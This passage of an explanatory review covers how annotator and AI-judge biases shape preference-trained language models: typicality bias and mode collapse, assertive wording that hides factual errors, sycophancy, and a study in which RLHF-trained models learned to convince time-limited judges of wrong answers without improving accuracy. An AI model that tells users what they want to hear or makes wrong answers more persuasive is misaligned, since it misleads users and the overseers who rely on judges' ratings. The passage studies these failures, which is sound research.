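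An experiment testing whether evidence reduces the effect of repetition would need to be larger than most in this field. Suppose repetition shifted acceptance of explanations by 0.37 on the z scale, as it does truth ratings. If evidence eliminated this effect, an experiment with about 90 people judging 16 explanations each would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If evidence only halved the effect, the experiment would need roughly 370 people, and more if repetition affects some people much more than others.

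## What models learn when they are trained on human preferences

Developers also use people's judgements to train language models, so whatever sways the judges can affect the answers that later readers see. A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers usually give it example answers to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on human preferences.

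Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Paid judges, called annotators, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the same choices without a separate reward model.

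The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means that annotators should choose that answer about 73% of the time.

A reward model learns only from annotators' choices. If annotators pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, the reward model will score confidence as if it were quality. Careless mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of choices, but a habit that annotators share does not. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, points out that annotators can all agree about an answer and still be wrong. Measuring agreement therefore won't reveal a shared habit, and collecting more choices only makes the model learn it more precisely.

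### A preference for predictable text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that one such habit is typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text. They draw on research into processing fluency and mere exposure, and represent the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r_true is the answer's real quality. The term p(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives y, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

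To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the more predictable answer was usually rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if predictability made no difference.

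Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. A clear, grammatical answer is more predictable and more useful than a muddled one, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality. The bias could also affect the correctness ratings. If annotators rated familiar-sounding errors as correct, some of the matched pairs would differ in actual correctness.

The test also did not measure familiarity directly. It used predictable wording as a proxy, based on a base model's probabilities. Those probabilities reflect the text the model was trained on, and nobody recorded what the annotators had read or heard before, so a sentence with a high probability could still have been new to them.

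Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because they didn't hold correctness fixed, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Reward models show a related tendency. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token (a word or part of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models overvalued frequent tokens. This suggests that a preference for common language can carry over into reward scores, although one-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot replies.

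### How a mild preference grows during training

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which stops the language model from chasing high scores with strange text. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does this best gives each answer a probability

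p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one must still rescale the results to add up to 100%. Putting the biased reward into this formula produces the factor exp((α/β) log p), which equals p raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p already there gives

p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The noise term disappears in the rescaling. When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent 1 + α/β changes their relative probabilities. Suppose α is twice β, so the exponent is 3, and the base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to about 77% and 23%. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60% and 40%.

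Zhang and colleagues use this formula to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving a few stock answers, such as the same joke. The formula also implies that accuracy can suffer when the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose people taking pravastatin ask a base model about grapefruit, and it wrongly tells them to avoid it 60% of the time and correctly tells them not to worry 40% of the time. If training on true quality favoured the correct answer by a factor of 3, the odds of that answer would become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With an exponent of 3, the odds would instead be (40/60)³ × 3, or about 0.89 to 1, and the model would give the correct answer only 47% of the time.

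Zhang and colleagues estimated α as 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't go directly into the exponent. If annotators respond to the average, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(nβ). For 200 tokens and a β of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, that is about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if the estimate is used directly.

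Even an exponent this close to 1 can have a large effect, because long answers differ enormously in probability. When one answer was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival, annotators favoured it by odds of about 1.42 to 1. In the optimal model for the biased reward, the odds of giving that answer rise by a factor of 1.42^(1/β), which is about 33 when β is 0.1. This shows how a mild preference among annotators can make a model much more likely to give predictable answers, although real training may stop well short of that optimum.

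Typicality bias is probably only one cause of mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO, the preference step, reduced it. After DPO, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test, all of the model's answers to the same question had the same meaning. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a different pattern in short stories by two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Stories written after supervised fine-tuning were 9% and 25% less surprising per token to an unrelated base model than stories by the families' own base models. After DPO, the figures were 7% and 24%. Most of the change had therefore happened before either family was trained on preferences.

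Training does not always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce text that is more varied than the text they are supposed to match. To show how much typicality bias contributes, researchers would have to remove it from the preference data, retrain the same base model and compare the results.

Models still seem able to give less typical answers after training. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the models' creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

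### Confident wording and missed errors

Annotators also respond to an answer's tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively and hid these instructions from the annotators. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality and another marked factual errors. The researchers then checked a smaller sample for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

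| Instruction to the model | Marked factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked far fewer errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. Their marks also reversed the researchers' accuracy ranking of the three kinds of answer, putting cautious answers last instead of first. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to score answers as more accurate when they sound sure.

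The researchers' own count of factual errors is rough. They checked 300 answers, or about 60 per instruction if divided evenly, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. They also knew what they were looking for. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But none of this explains why the crowdworkers missed so many errors overall.

The crowdworkers could look up evidence, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, so careful research would have lowered their hourly pay, and few of them probably did much.

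Factual errors affect overall quality ratings even less. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a refusal to answer lowered a response's rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in an answer when the researchers had paired it with the wrong prompt, although its facts had not changed. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first, which then affects how they judge particular faults.

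The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, the one model in the study that had gone through full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. But it differed from them in many other ways, and the researchers call this finding preliminary.

### Answers that agree with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer an answer when it matches the user's views. According to Hosking and colleagues, the same study also found that training a model on preferences can make it less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

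If annotators reward agreement, the model does better by inferring the user's opinion from the question and adjusting its answer to fit, whereas typicality bias pushes it towards the same answer for everyone. If the man with the pravastatin asks, "I can't drink this any more, can I?", the model might tell him that he should give up grapefruit. If he asks, "Surely one glass is all right?", it might say the juice is fine, and neither reply would tell him much that he didn't already believe.

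The models in these 2023 studies are long out of date, but the same biases remain a concern in newer preference data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, lists answer style and sycophancy among the biases that may affect users' votes.

### When persuasion pays as well as accuracy

A model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing, and both may earn the same reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and annotators accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training makes three quarters of the answers right and those two rates stay the same, overall acceptance rises to 70%. It also rises to 70% if accuracy stays the same but annotators now accept 60% of the wrong answers. When the questions are hard, making wrong answers more convincing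 may be easier than improving accuracy.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that models can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained models with RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then had people judge the answers in limited time. Training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but not better at the tasks. People also accepted a larger share of the models' wrong answers after training than before.

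This problem arises when judges can't check the answers well. Some developers now add training on tasks where a program can verify the result, such as mathematics. OLMo-2's final training stage included such tasks. In this training, a wrong answer gets no reward, even if its explanation is persuasive. Questions about a patient's medicines or a new business idea rarely allow such a check, so a model still depends on someone's judgement for those.

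### How annotators read

Annotators can't penalise an error they never read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read before choosing between two answers. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

Participants rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more words towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, although the chosen answers were slightly longer. Stopping early is sensible when an answer is plainly bad, but annotators who have already made up their minds may miss a correction or an important exception, which often comes last.

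Participants reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. The researchers interpret this as a final check on the choice. Participants may also have been confirming a first impression, since a reader who wanted to test the choice might have reread the other answer.

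Participants often disagreed about which answer was better, and their choices matched the original label for each pair only 59% of the time. But people who agreed had read about the same share of the words as people who disagreed, so discarding disputed choices won't remove the effects of incomplete reading.

Using the mouse slowed people down, and some complained about it, so they may have skipped more than they would in ordinary text. But *compar:IA* cites other research that supports the finding. This work describes a "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on preferences, and *compar:IA* reports that models can learn this bias from the data. Training on such choices would reward a model for opening with a confident verdict, and would do little to reward careful treatment of the exceptions at the end.

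### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, because models are cheap and process the full text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI judges that can process images as well as text. Each judge received an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answers the same, 84 right and 96 wrong, and changed only the accompanying explanations.

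The acceptance rates below are averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 |

Explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept answers. Their average ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination) rose by less than 0.1, which could be due to chance. They missed many more errors, but their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

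Explanations had this effect only when they supported the particular answer. Generic filler made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much less willing. On average, persuasive techniques added nothing to a plain justification.

Plausible explanations swayed these judges even though they could see the evidence throughout. But many of them couldn't interpret that evidence well. On their own, they answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average, so they may have relied on the explanation when they could learn little from the image. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of questions.

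AI judges might also learn people's preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which AI judges gave easily predicted text higher scores than people did. To see whether training causes this, they had OLMo-2 and Zephyr models from each stage of training judge pairs of stories. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. For the pairs that differed most in predictability, the data can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points.

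These were small models with 7 billion parameters, judging stories written from only ten prompts, so results might differ for larger judges or factual answers. Training did change the judges in other ways. Story length and the order of the two stories influenced them more than before, and one judge, asked which text was more creative, chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.
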